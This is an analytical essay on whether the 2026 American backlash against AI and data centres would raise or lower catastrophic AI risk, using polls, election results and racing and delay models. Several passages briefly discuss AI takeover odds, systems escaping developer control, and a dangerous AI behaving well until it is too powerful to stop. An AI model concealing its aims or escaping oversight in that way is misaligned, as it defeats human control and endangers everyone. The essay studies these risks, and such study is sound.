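# Whether a public backlash against AI would reduce or increase catastrophic AI risk

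## What the backlash against AI is and how strong it has become

The backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is broad public hostility to the technology, the companies that make it and the data centres that run it. People express it in opinion polls, votes, protests, boycotts and, occasionally, violence. In the United States it became an electoral force in 2026, when candidates for Congress and governor campaigned against data centres and dozens of towns voted on whether to restrict them. Data centres attract much of the hostility because they are the visible part of the industry. They are large buildings full of computers that supply the computing power ("compute") developers need to train and run AI systems.

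Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, a permanent loss of human control or an irreversible seizure of power. Discussion of it centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a handful of well-funded companies build. The public usually complains about a broader range of harms. People who object to a nearby data centre, for example, mostly worry about power bills, water or noise. Their objections could still change the odds of a catastrophe, because frontier developers need land, electricity, staff and political permission, and angry voters can affect their access to all four.

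Public hostility to AI might lower catastrophic risk by slowing frontier development and pushing governments to regulate it, or might raise the risk by making development more reckless and governments less able to manage it.

How much the backlash can raise or lower catastrophic AI risk depends partly on its salience, meaning how much the issue matters to people when they vote. A voter can strongly oppose data centres and still choose a senator based on grocery prices.

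Some of the hostility is towards AI itself, not just data centres. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), on jasmi.news, the journalist Jasmine Sun defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", something that billionaires push onto an unwilling public. She says AI populists don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them or whether driverless taxis are a bit safer, because they object to the social change that comes with the products. It is hard to see what a company could offer people who object to AI as a whole, whereas it can perhaps win over a neighbour who dislikes the noise by choosing a better site or paying the town.

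### Dislike of AI and support for safety rules

Hostility to AI in polls doesn't always mean support for AI safety, because opposition to data centres can grow without increasing demand for regulation. The best evidence is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026), which compares a survey of 1,320 American adults, taken between 16 June and 19 July 2026, with one that ended in March. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, but the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 68% both times. The two shares should have moved together if they reflected a single attitude.

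Even so, that group is large and includes most Republicans. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland reported in *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 80% of Americans, and 79% of Republicans, favour a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. Some 78% would require new AI programs to pass a government test before making decisions on matters such as insurance claims, loans or hiring. In the competitive states and districts surveyed, large majorities in both parties also favoured international treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs.

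The treaty question is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. The domestic test covers bias, privacy and security in software that handles loan applications, and a system that could help someone build a weapon could presumably still pass it.

In a Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to support a candidate who wants stricter guardrails on AI, WSHU reported in *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Tim Malloy, the university's polling analyst, described the choice as between a candidate who would "slow it down a bit" and one who is "more go, go, go". The poll is good evidence of which side voters take, but respondents did not have to give anything up to choose guardrails, so it is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice for them.

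### How many people object, and how much it weighs with them

The best-known figure comes from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a survey conducted from 2 to 18 March 2026. It found that 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre where they live, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while only 7% were strongly in favour. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, a figure that has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed local data centres, but strong opposition was more common among Democrats (56%) than Republicans (39%).

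The exact level of opposition is uncertain. Annenberg's 49% comes from a survey that ended in the same month as Gallup's, and a 22-point gap between two national surveys is too wide to be due to chance. Differences in question wording and answer options probably explain most of it. The rise that Annenberg measured is stronger evidence than either starting figure, and by the autumn Quinnipiac, too, found that nearly three-quarters of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

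Far fewer people put AI near the top of their concerns. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in an online survey of 8,559 people that the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ran on 22–25 January, though it had gained more in importance over the past year than any other issue. By then it had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, petrol prices and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*. The Economist still cited the 29th place in mid-2026, in a leading article that Mint republished, but the ranking reflects opinion in January.

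*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of leading with the 69% who think a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful while downplaying a near-even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. ITIF also objects that the firm tested a political advertisement with a baseless claim about job losses. These are fair complaints about presentation, but they do little to undermine the ranking, which makes AI look like a minor issue and so would hardly help a firm trying to exaggerate public alarm.

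In October 2026, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* reported that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, within two points of abortion and gun policy. That is probably a better showing than its 29th place on January's longer list, since Pew's list presumably leaves out many minor issues, though lists of different lengths are hard to compare. AI was very important to 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates and 34% of those who supported Republicans.

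Pew also found that 61% of voters dislike political leaders who support local data centres, while 8% like such leaders. Politicians will think the issue can end a career or that it can wait, depending on whether they read only this result or only the ranking.

The politics of AI look quieter outside the United States. The Economist's article describes AI as unpopular across the West, and Europe and Canada as more risk-averse than America, but it places the fiercest fights so far in America. It notes that Andy Burnham, then Britain's prime minister-in-waiting, had barely mentioned AI. Its Asian example is from South Korea, where Samsung workers threatened to strike for special payouts after chipmaking profits soared. They wanted a larger share of the gains from the AI boom, not less AI. These are a magazine's impressions, not poll results, but they are consistent with the view that dislike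 of AI is common in rich democracies and that organised electoral opposition is, so far, mainly American.

### The November 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress and took at least five governors' offices from the Republicans. Data centres were an issue throughout the campaign. The Associated Press reported in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning them, and that Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one.

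In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Some 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Data centres probably weren't a decisive issue, even though the first two figures add up to 56%. In the Associated Press's own voter poll, about a quarter of voters called data centres crucial, well below the shares who gave great weight to government corruption or the cost of living. The political scientist Barbara Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, points out that about two-thirds of the 56% were Democrats, and she advises care with exit polls in general. Such answers can mislead, because someone who was always going to vote Democratic and has seen months of advertisements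 about data centres may well name them as a reason afterwards.

Republican voters are the more telling group because they disliked data centres but did not give the issue much weight when voting. Most of them opposed a data centre in their area, and those who did still predominantly voted Republican, CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

The local ballot measures are cleaner evidence, because voters could answer a question about data centres without choosing a party. Published totals differ, but in each of them all but one of the decided measures went in favour of restrictions. The most complete count, in the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), covers 41 measures in ten states on 3 November. All have now been counted, and 40 results favoured new limits or requirements. Redbud Consulting, a polling and data firm, lists 47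 measures in twelve states. When the Associated Press reported that figure, 45 of the measures had full counts and restrictions had won in 44. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, gives the election reference site Ballotpedia's total for the whole of 2026 as at least 50 measures, with 47 decided and 46 of those for greater limits.

The difference therefore comes partly from dates and places, and probably also from what each compiler counts as a data-centre measure. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, for example, mentions one tracker that listed 13 proposals to permit data centres alongside 33 to limit them. The restrictive side's one defeat came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a project was already in progress.

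The margins averaged 49 points, according to Trish, and restrictions won in both deeply Republican Edgewater, Florida, and solidly Democratic Alhambra, California, which is hard to explain as a side effect of a good year for Democrats. But the electorate was tiny. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 265,967 votes, though that number is approximate because its tallies of measures passed and still pending don't add up. Towns that hold such votes are also likely to already be in a dispute, so they aren't a fair sample of the country. Many of the measures were also modest. The National Law Review describes caps on electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and pauses as short as 180 days.

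It is much harder to establish whether hostility to AI decided who went to Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argued that lawmakers with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose. The magazine had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). It reported that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The 60% may include a third senator, from South Carolina, but Newsweek mentions her because she received AI industry money, not because she had a booster score. The House figure of 87% is correct, since 13 of the 15 Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters.

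Even the correct figure can't support the claim without a base rate, which Newsweek doesn't give. Suppose four in five House Republicans had booster scores. Fifteen losers picked at random would then include about twelve boosters, so thirteen would not be unusual. Showing that members lost their seats because they supported AI would require comparing boosters with sceptics of the same party in similarly competitive districts.

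Party affiliation complicates this evidence. On data centres, Newsweek's scores average 3.64 for Republicans in Congress and 1.97 for Democrats, so a wave against Republicans would remove many data-centre supporters even if AI influenced no votes. There is plenty of evidence for such a wave. CBS News (2026) found that voters were unhappy about prices and the economy, and called the election a referendum on President Trump. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that efforts to make it a data-centre election were "wish-casting". He has an interest in saying so, but the exit polls mostly support his view of the national result. The economic and data-centre explanations also overlap. Democrats attacked data centres largely as a cause of high electricity bills, so a voter angry about bills counts towards both.

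Some individual races are more suggestive. In Utah, the president of the state senate, J. Stuart Adams, lost a Republican primary in June over a data-centre complex planned for 40,000 acres, as The New Republic recounts. Because this was a Republican primary, a Democratic wave can't explain his loss. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted lost months after the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee warned that data centres were an "anchor" around his neck. The result in Texas is harder to interpret. Governor Greg Abbott had promoted the state as the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new data-centre permits as opinion turned, but still lost. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only". Voters may have punished him for changing his position late and half-heartedly, or they may have wanted a Democrat and cared little about his position on data centres.

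According to the tracking project Data Center Watch, 32 of the 34 winners in governors' races that the Associated Press had called support stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres, and 12 support bans or moratoriums (temporary legal halts to approving or building them). David Crowley, the Democrat who won in Wisconsin, opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent pressed him on it, and then supported one. The proposals he is now discussing would make developers disclose their water and energy use, require community support before a project goes ahead, and protect households and taxpayers from the energy costs. They would apply equally to data centres that train the most capable AI systems and those that store people's photographs.

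## How to reckon the effect of backlash on the chance of catastrophe

To work out how a backlash changes the chance of an AI catastrophe, it helps to sort the developers who might build a dangerous AI system into groups and give each group two numbers. One is w, the chance that the group is first to build such a system. The other is r, the chance of a catastrophe if it is. Multiplying them for each group and adding up the results gives R, the overall chance of catastrophe:

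R = sum of w × r

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a two-player race with much the same variables. Each player has some chance of winning, and a winner who raced avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, so r is 0.15.

Backlash can affect the chance of catastrophe in four ways. First, it may slow everyone's progress toward a dangerous system if angry towns block enough sites. Second, it can affect how well people use the extra time, since a company could spend another year either testing its models or lobbying against the towns. Third, it can change who is ahead if it hits some developers harder than others. Fourth, it can improve or worsen the rules developers work under and the government's ability to respond to an emergency, such as an AI system escaping its maker's control. A change in who is ahead affects w, and the other changes mostly affect r.

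Some researchers think politics could change r a lot. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. These are one researcher's guesses, but political will matters a great deal if they are even roughly right.

A larger panel expected less from modest measures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several anonymous rounds. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, five were still above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the centralization of power. But a loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic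 in this study, which is far milder than mass death or permanent loss of control, so its percentages can't serve as values of r.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a cautious group of developers has an 80% chance of being first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. A less cautious group has a 20% chance of being first and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. R is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.14.

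Now suppose a backlash pushes the cautious group to test more carefully, and its r falls to 0.07. The backlash also slows the group down, so the less cautious group becomes more likely to be first.

| Illustrative case | Cautious group's w | Cautious group's r | Less cautious group's w | Less cautious group's r | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backlash | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.140 |
| Backlash costs the cautious group 20 points of w | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.162 |
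| Backlash costs the cautious group 5 points of w | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.30 | about 0.128 |

The cautious group becomes safer by the same amount in both backlash cases, but R rises in one and falls in the other. The break-even point is where 0.07w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.14, or w of about 0.70. So this backlash lowers the risk if it reduces the cautious group's chance of being first by less than about ten percentage points, and raises the risk if it reduces that chance by more.

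How far the cautious group's chance of being first can fall before R rises depends on how reckless its rivals are. If the less cautious group's r were 0.50 instead of 0.30, the margin would shrink from ten points to about six. If the rivals were no more dangerous than the cautious group was at the start, the cautious group could lose its whole chance of being first without raising R. People who agree that a backlash would make the leading companies more careful can therefore still disagree about whether it is good, because they disagree about how reckless the runner-up is.

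A backlash might also slow the less cautious group more than the other. If that group's chance of being first fell from 20% to 10%, R would drop to 0.12 without anyone becoming more careful.

### When delay helps

Delay alone does not change R. If every developer takes two years longer but builds the same system, with the same precautions and under the same rules, each w and r stays the same. The delay still has some value, because people get two more years before the danger arrives.

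*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that makes the condition clearer. Carlsmith compares a developer's "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely, with its "capability frontier", the level it has reached. Development is safe only while the safety range is above the frontier, so slowing the frontier helps if the safety range keeps rising. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing holds the safety range back, because much safety research consists of evaluating existing systems, and racing leaves researchers less time with systems at each level. Competition also draws people away from safety work. These are good reasons to expect some benefit from a delay, but they don't establish how much safety work people would do if angry voters forced the delay on the industry.

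*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a similar idea as a game between two firms. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed, g. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, disaster can strike at any moment, and a larger gap never makes it less likely. A pause doesn't remove this danger until the threshold catches up with existing systems, which takes D/g if the gap is D. Halving g, the speed of safety progress, doubles both the wait and the danger that accumulates during it.

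Delay can also raise the risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of having a system of a given capability around, which accumulates every month, from the danger of each step up to a stronger system. Going slower gives researchers more time to learn before each step, but it also means more months at each level, so an extra month of delay can add more danger than it removes. For example, if the monthly danger is the same at every level and the steps add none, a slower developer is exposed for longer before reaching the end of the period, where Gan assumes the danger stops.

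In Gan's baseline, however, delay greatly reduces the risk. Three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe during that period is 75%. A common limit on all three companies lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. Near full speed, one extra month lowers the chance from 75% to roughly 73%.

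These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Gan also assumes that a year of safety research removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later level. In the model, safety learning depends on the share of a company's compute that goes to safety, not the amount, so a chip shortage wouldn't slow it. Real safety researchers need chips too, so the model slightly overstates the benefit of a delay caused by blocking data centres.

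The effect of a backlash also depends on whether everyone slows down. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model with a leader and a follower. With the same 18-month period, a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 29% even if the leader starts its pause at the best moment. If both pause for 24 months, the chance is 6.7%, though part of that difference is presumably due to the longer pause. A backlash that restrains only one company or country looks more like the leader pausing alone.

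### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

How much delay is worth having depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom works this out for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year. A successful launch brings medicine good enough to raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, and a failed launch kills everyone. The chance of failure starts at p and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety work proceeds. The best time to launch is then:

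t = (1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here k is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waits below for an AI that would have a 20% chance of killing everyone if launched immediately. The formula gives the risk that remains at launch after each wait.

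| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8.1 months | About 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | About 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | About 1% |

The longest waits make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate speed. If it barely progresses, waiting achieves little, and if it progresses very fast, it is soon finished.

The wait in the 10% row is short because the benefit and harm of waiting nearly cancel. A year's delay would lower the chance of disaster by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and an immediate launch would have given each of them an 80% chance of being saved, so the delay would also lose about two points.

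Bostrom's model chooses these waits to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, so none of them minimises catastrophic risk. The model therefore counts the roughly 60 million deaths each year against delay and gives no weight to future generations. R leaves out ordinary deaths.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) asks when to deploy superintelligence to give humanity the best chance of surviving, which is a question closer to R. In this model, it is best to wait until the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe deployment has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If the AI risk falls by 10% a year and the other risks add up to 0.1% a year, that means waiting until the AI risk is about 1%. Starting from 20%, this takes about 29 years, whereas Bostrom's formula gives eight months for the same starting risk and rate of safety progress.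 Almost all of the difference comes from what each model counts as a loss from waiting.

Someone who looks only at R can easily forget the other risks in Binder's model. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a delay can lower the risk from AI and still raise the total risk, because safe superintelligence might have protected people from dangers such as engineered diseases. McAleese's rule of thumb is that delay tends to reduce the total risk when AI is a large part of it.

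Bostrom's choice of whose lives to count in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew plenty of criticism. One critic on LessWrong argued that it determines the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the choice as correct all things considered, only as worth exploring. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster. That is partly fair, since several of Bostrom's scenarios favour moving quickly through the early years, but many of them also favour a pause at the end.

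Bostrom's case for a late pause is the part of his analysis most useful for judging a backlash, because it depends much more on how safety research works than on whose lives count. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have the dangerous system, since researchers can then test it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5% a year beforehand and at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months afterwards. If the risk starts at 20%, an extra year beforehand would lower it only to 19%, while those 3.6 months would lower it to about 14%. The rates are guesses, but if the pattern is right, blocking data centres today delays AI when delay reduces the risk least. A law that lets a government order a pause later could reduce the risk much more.

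### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats w and r as separate numbers, but in practice they affect each other. A cautious developer that is comfortably ahead of its nearest rival can use some of that lead time for testing. If the lead shrinks, the developer may cut the tests short, and its rivals may hurry too once they see a chance of winning. In the favourable backlash case from the worked example, R fell to about 0.128. If the less cautious group's r rises from 0.30 to 0.35 because it is now rushing, R returns to 0.14 and the backlash no longer reduces the risk.

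Some of these links are helpful, as when rivals partly slow down in response to one company's restraint, but others can make a precaution backfire. Binder notes that spreading a safety technique can increase overall risk if it makes a reckless developer just confident enough to deploy a system that is still too dangerous.

The worked example also assumes that somebody eventually builds the dangerous system, since the two values of w add up to 1. A backlash strong enough to produce a lasting ban might prevent that. If it created a 10% chance that nobody ever built the system, and changed nothing else, R would fall from 0.14 to 0.126.

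A single value of R also can't show how an effect changes sign as the backlash grows. Moderate anger might get a testing law passed while the cautious group keeps most of its lead. Much stronger anger might add little to the law and eliminate the group's lead. The question of whether backlash raises or lowers the risk may therefore have no answer unless it specifies how strong the backlash is.

Timing can also reverse an effect. During a pause, companies may stockpile chips and researchers may find better methods. This unused potential, called an overhang, allows a sudden jump in capability once the pause ends. McAleese lists a hardware overhang among the factors that could make AI more dangerous. If a pause ended just before developers reached a dangerous level of capability, they might pass through that level quickly, with less time for testing than if nobody had paused.

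## What people are angry about and what drives catastrophic risk

People who object to AI mostly name harms they can see or expect to suffer, and few of their complaints are about catastrophe. They include neighbours of data centres, workers who fear for their jobs, parents who worry about what chatbots say to their children, and artists who object that companies trained AI on their work without asking. Others dislike AI surveillance or resent the fortunes that technology companies are making.

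A complaint can bear on frontier AI without mentioning it. *AI backlash* (Lim, 2026) describes a July protest against a data centre in Michigan that the developer Related Digital is building for Oracle and OpenAI. One demonstrator held a sign reading "Water is Life". This protest about water was also a protest against compute for a frontier developer, whether or not anyone there cared about that.

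The AI harms that worry people most aren't always the ones they are most willing to act on. In a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, the top worry was AI replacing human relationships, followed by job loss. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, found a different order in a 2026 trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various AI harms. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

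Part of the reason may be that people notice what an AI system produces more readily than the decisions behind it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States scenarios in which a fictional AI tool went wrong. Participants were widely aware of made-up answers, but they often missed failures that began with how developers collected data or released the system. The scenarios involved everyday uses such as recipes and trivia questions, so the study offers little direct evidence about catastrophic risk. But much of that risk also depends on how companies train, test and release their systems, and outsiders rarely see those decisions.

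### What experts fear

The study of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues provides a list of risks to compare with the public's. It is a Delphi study, so the experts could revise their answers between rounds after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

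The experts' answers for five drivers of catastrophic risk were as follows.

| Driver | What it means | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or goals of its own | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to make or use weapons and malware | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | AI giving its owners and controllers far more power and wealth | 18.0% | 11% |
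| Loss of control | AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive haste | Developers or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

Because the study set a low threshold for a catastrophe, these figures are more useful for comparing risks than as probabilities. The ratings may also be skewed towards alarm, because some experts volunteered and all of them rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. As few as 34 people rated some risks. False information was also among the five most severe risks on average, but the first and fifth were only 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale, so the order of the five means little.

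The experts' concerns overlap with the public's more than the table shows. Even with mitigations, the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same as dangerous capabilities, and gave inequality and unemployment 11%. One expert cited the energy that data centres and large models consume, which is close to what people living near data centres say. The low threshold for a catastrophe probably explains much of this overlap, since job losses could meet it by costing $100 billion, without killing anyone or putting anyone permanently in power.

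Concentration of power is a more important overlap. Saeri and colleagues define it to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so voters who resent technology billionaires share a concern that the experts rank highly. Surveillance can also concentrate power, because a government that can watch everyone is harder to remove. Job loss may be connected too. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is spread out today partly because economies and states need people's labour and consent. If AI replaces that labour, strikes and perhaps votes become less effective.

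The experts and the public differ most over whom to hold responsible. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and comparatively little to companies that supply computing infrastructure. Yet the public directs much of its anger at data centres.

### What six popular demands would do

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, so the links in this table are reasoning, not survey results.

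| Demand | Driver it would touch | How |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on letting AI alone fire workers | Loss of control, slightly | Keeps a person in charge of one kind of decision, but does not limit what frontier systems can do |
| Local data-centre ban | Dangerous capabilities and competitive haste, possibly | Could slow frontier training if developers can't find the compute elsewhere |
| Copyright limits | Dangerous capabilities, weakly | Make training data scarcer or more expensive, though novels and songs probably add little to a system's skill at hacking |
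| Child-safety rules | Loss of control, indirectly | Make developers test and restrict how chatbots treat children, and may create a regulator that could later check for other dangers |
| Independent audits | Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control | Let outsiders find dangers before release, provided they test for these dangers and someone can act on the results |
| Halt to superintelligence | Dangerous capabilities, loss of control, competitive haste | Stops developers building the most dangerous systems if every leading country enforces it, but leaves the misuse of existing systems |

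The demands that follow most directly from people's grievances tend to do the least to reduce catastrophic risk. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on the backlash to reduce it, because politicians have reason to fix what people complain about. Suppose a state makes data centres pay for their own power lines and keeps them away from houses. Residents get what they wanted and their anger fades, but the developer trains the same system on the same schedule. In the worked example, R stays at 0.14. Passing a law on dangerous capabilities could even become harder if legislators feel they have already dealt with AI.

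However, public anger could also help pass safety rules. Most Americans already support a federal AI regulator, and a legislator can put an audit requirement in the same bill as relief from high power prices. Such a bill may win votes that a technical safety bill could never attract by itself. But someone has to write the audit requirement and insist on keeping it, since residents who mainly want cheaper electricity have little reason to notice if it is dropped.

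### Could job losses lead to a ban on frontier AI?

Voters don't need to care about catastrophe if something they want for other reasons would also prevent it. In *Automation and its Discontents* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2025), Sterri and Skjelbred make this case about job loss, which they argue could turn labour movements around the world against AI and lead to an enforceable international ban on frontier research.

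They are answering *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI. The science could stall, or humanity could ban research into extremely powerful systems. If such systems are built, they might have no goals that lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable those that do. Cappelen and colleagues call the ban a "cultural plateau" and see three obstacles to it: there is no global agreement that AI threatens humanity's survival, governments and companies want its benefits, and a developer that stops alone leaves its rivals to create the danger anyway. They think an accident might help by convincing people of the danger and giving governments an obvious capability to ban, so they propose that people who want a ban should be ready to make use of accidents.

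Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that an accident will give a useful warning. A dangerous AI system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop, and companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they can fix. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss. If automation came quickly, people would lose jobs faster than they could retrain, and some wouldn't retrain for work they expected AI to take next. Unions, perhaps with support from small businesses, would organise and press governments in many countries to sign and enforce a ban. Freezing AI development to save jobs would also protect everyone from more powerful systems.

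The argument depends on job losses being rapid. If they were slow, governments could make small concessions along the way, and workers might blame themselves for falling behind. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that campaigners for a ban might therefore have to support faster automation for a while and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They concede that this is ethically dubious and might be self-defeating if the public found out.

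It is far from clear that job losses would come before dangerous AI. A developer can use a new system internally at once, while other businesses may take years to adopt it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that frontier AI costs so much that investors will insist on profitable products along the way, so rapid automation should come first. But a company can earn money from tools that help workers without replacing them, and investors sometimes fund years of losses. Sterri and Skjelbred also say that businesses have been slow to adopt AI that could already do much knowledge work. They treat this as a reason to speed up automation, but it also supports the objection that the backlash would come too late. Their better point is that the expectation of mass unemployment may be enough to mobilise people before the layoffs, since many workers are already anxious.

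In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that the pressure would cross borders. If unrest led to a ban in Europe, the United States and China could carry on and expect faster economic growth as a result. Unhappy American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. China's only legal trade union federation is under Communist Party control, so Chinese unions seem unlikely to join an international campaign against their government's wishes. A government that feared unrest might restrict AI anyway, but it would probably stop companies laying people off before it stopped research.

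Cappelen and colleagues also know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in an industry. The Luddites, English textile workers who fought new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed to stop it. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law that Cappelen and colleagues trace to worries about automation. But other states gain little from allowing self-service, whereas a country that kept developing AI might gain a great deal.

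This history is weaker evidence against a temporary ban. Labour unrest seems to have delayed automation in the past, and Sterri and Skjelbred would count a moratorium as a success if it gave safety researchers more time. But they worry that an angry labour movement might stigmatise or ban safety research along with other AI research, in which case the delay would achieve much less.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that workers who want to keep their jobs will also want a ban on research. Severance pay, retraining or a rule against replacing staff with AI would help a threatened worker directly, and none of them would stop a frontier developer. The Samsung workers in South Korea, for instance, wanted a payout rather than a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves say that a ban on deploying AI probably wouldn't prevent research, and that lifting it later could release much more powerful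 systems all at once. So their plan depends on unions holding out for a research ban when a different deal would help their members sooner.

Rapid automation might also leave unions weakest when their members are angriest, because it reduces employers' need for the workers who would strike. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI becomes harder to get rid of as an economy uses it more widely, so fast automation could make a ban more popular but less achievable. They are unsure which effect would be larger.

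Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance the job losses come in time, an even chance the movement then spreads across borders, and an even chance it then holds out for a ban. The chance of a ban is then one in eight. If a ban would stop anyone from ever building the dangerous system, that chance would lower R in the worked example from 0.14 to about 0.12.

But Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment could itself raise the risk by increasing the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, bringing authoritarian governments to power and worsening tensions between countries. If the unrest raised R from 0.14 to 0.16 whenever no ban followed, it would cancel the benefit. Encouraging job losses in the hope of a ban therefore seems unwise unless the chance of a ban is well above one in eight or the unrest adds very little risk.

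### Whether extinction warnings distract from immediate harms

Safety advocates could instead try to persuade people who are angry about jobs or data centres to worry about catastrophe as well. Some critics of AI companies object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, safety advocates could lose potential allies by campaigning about extinction.

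*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on this question, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

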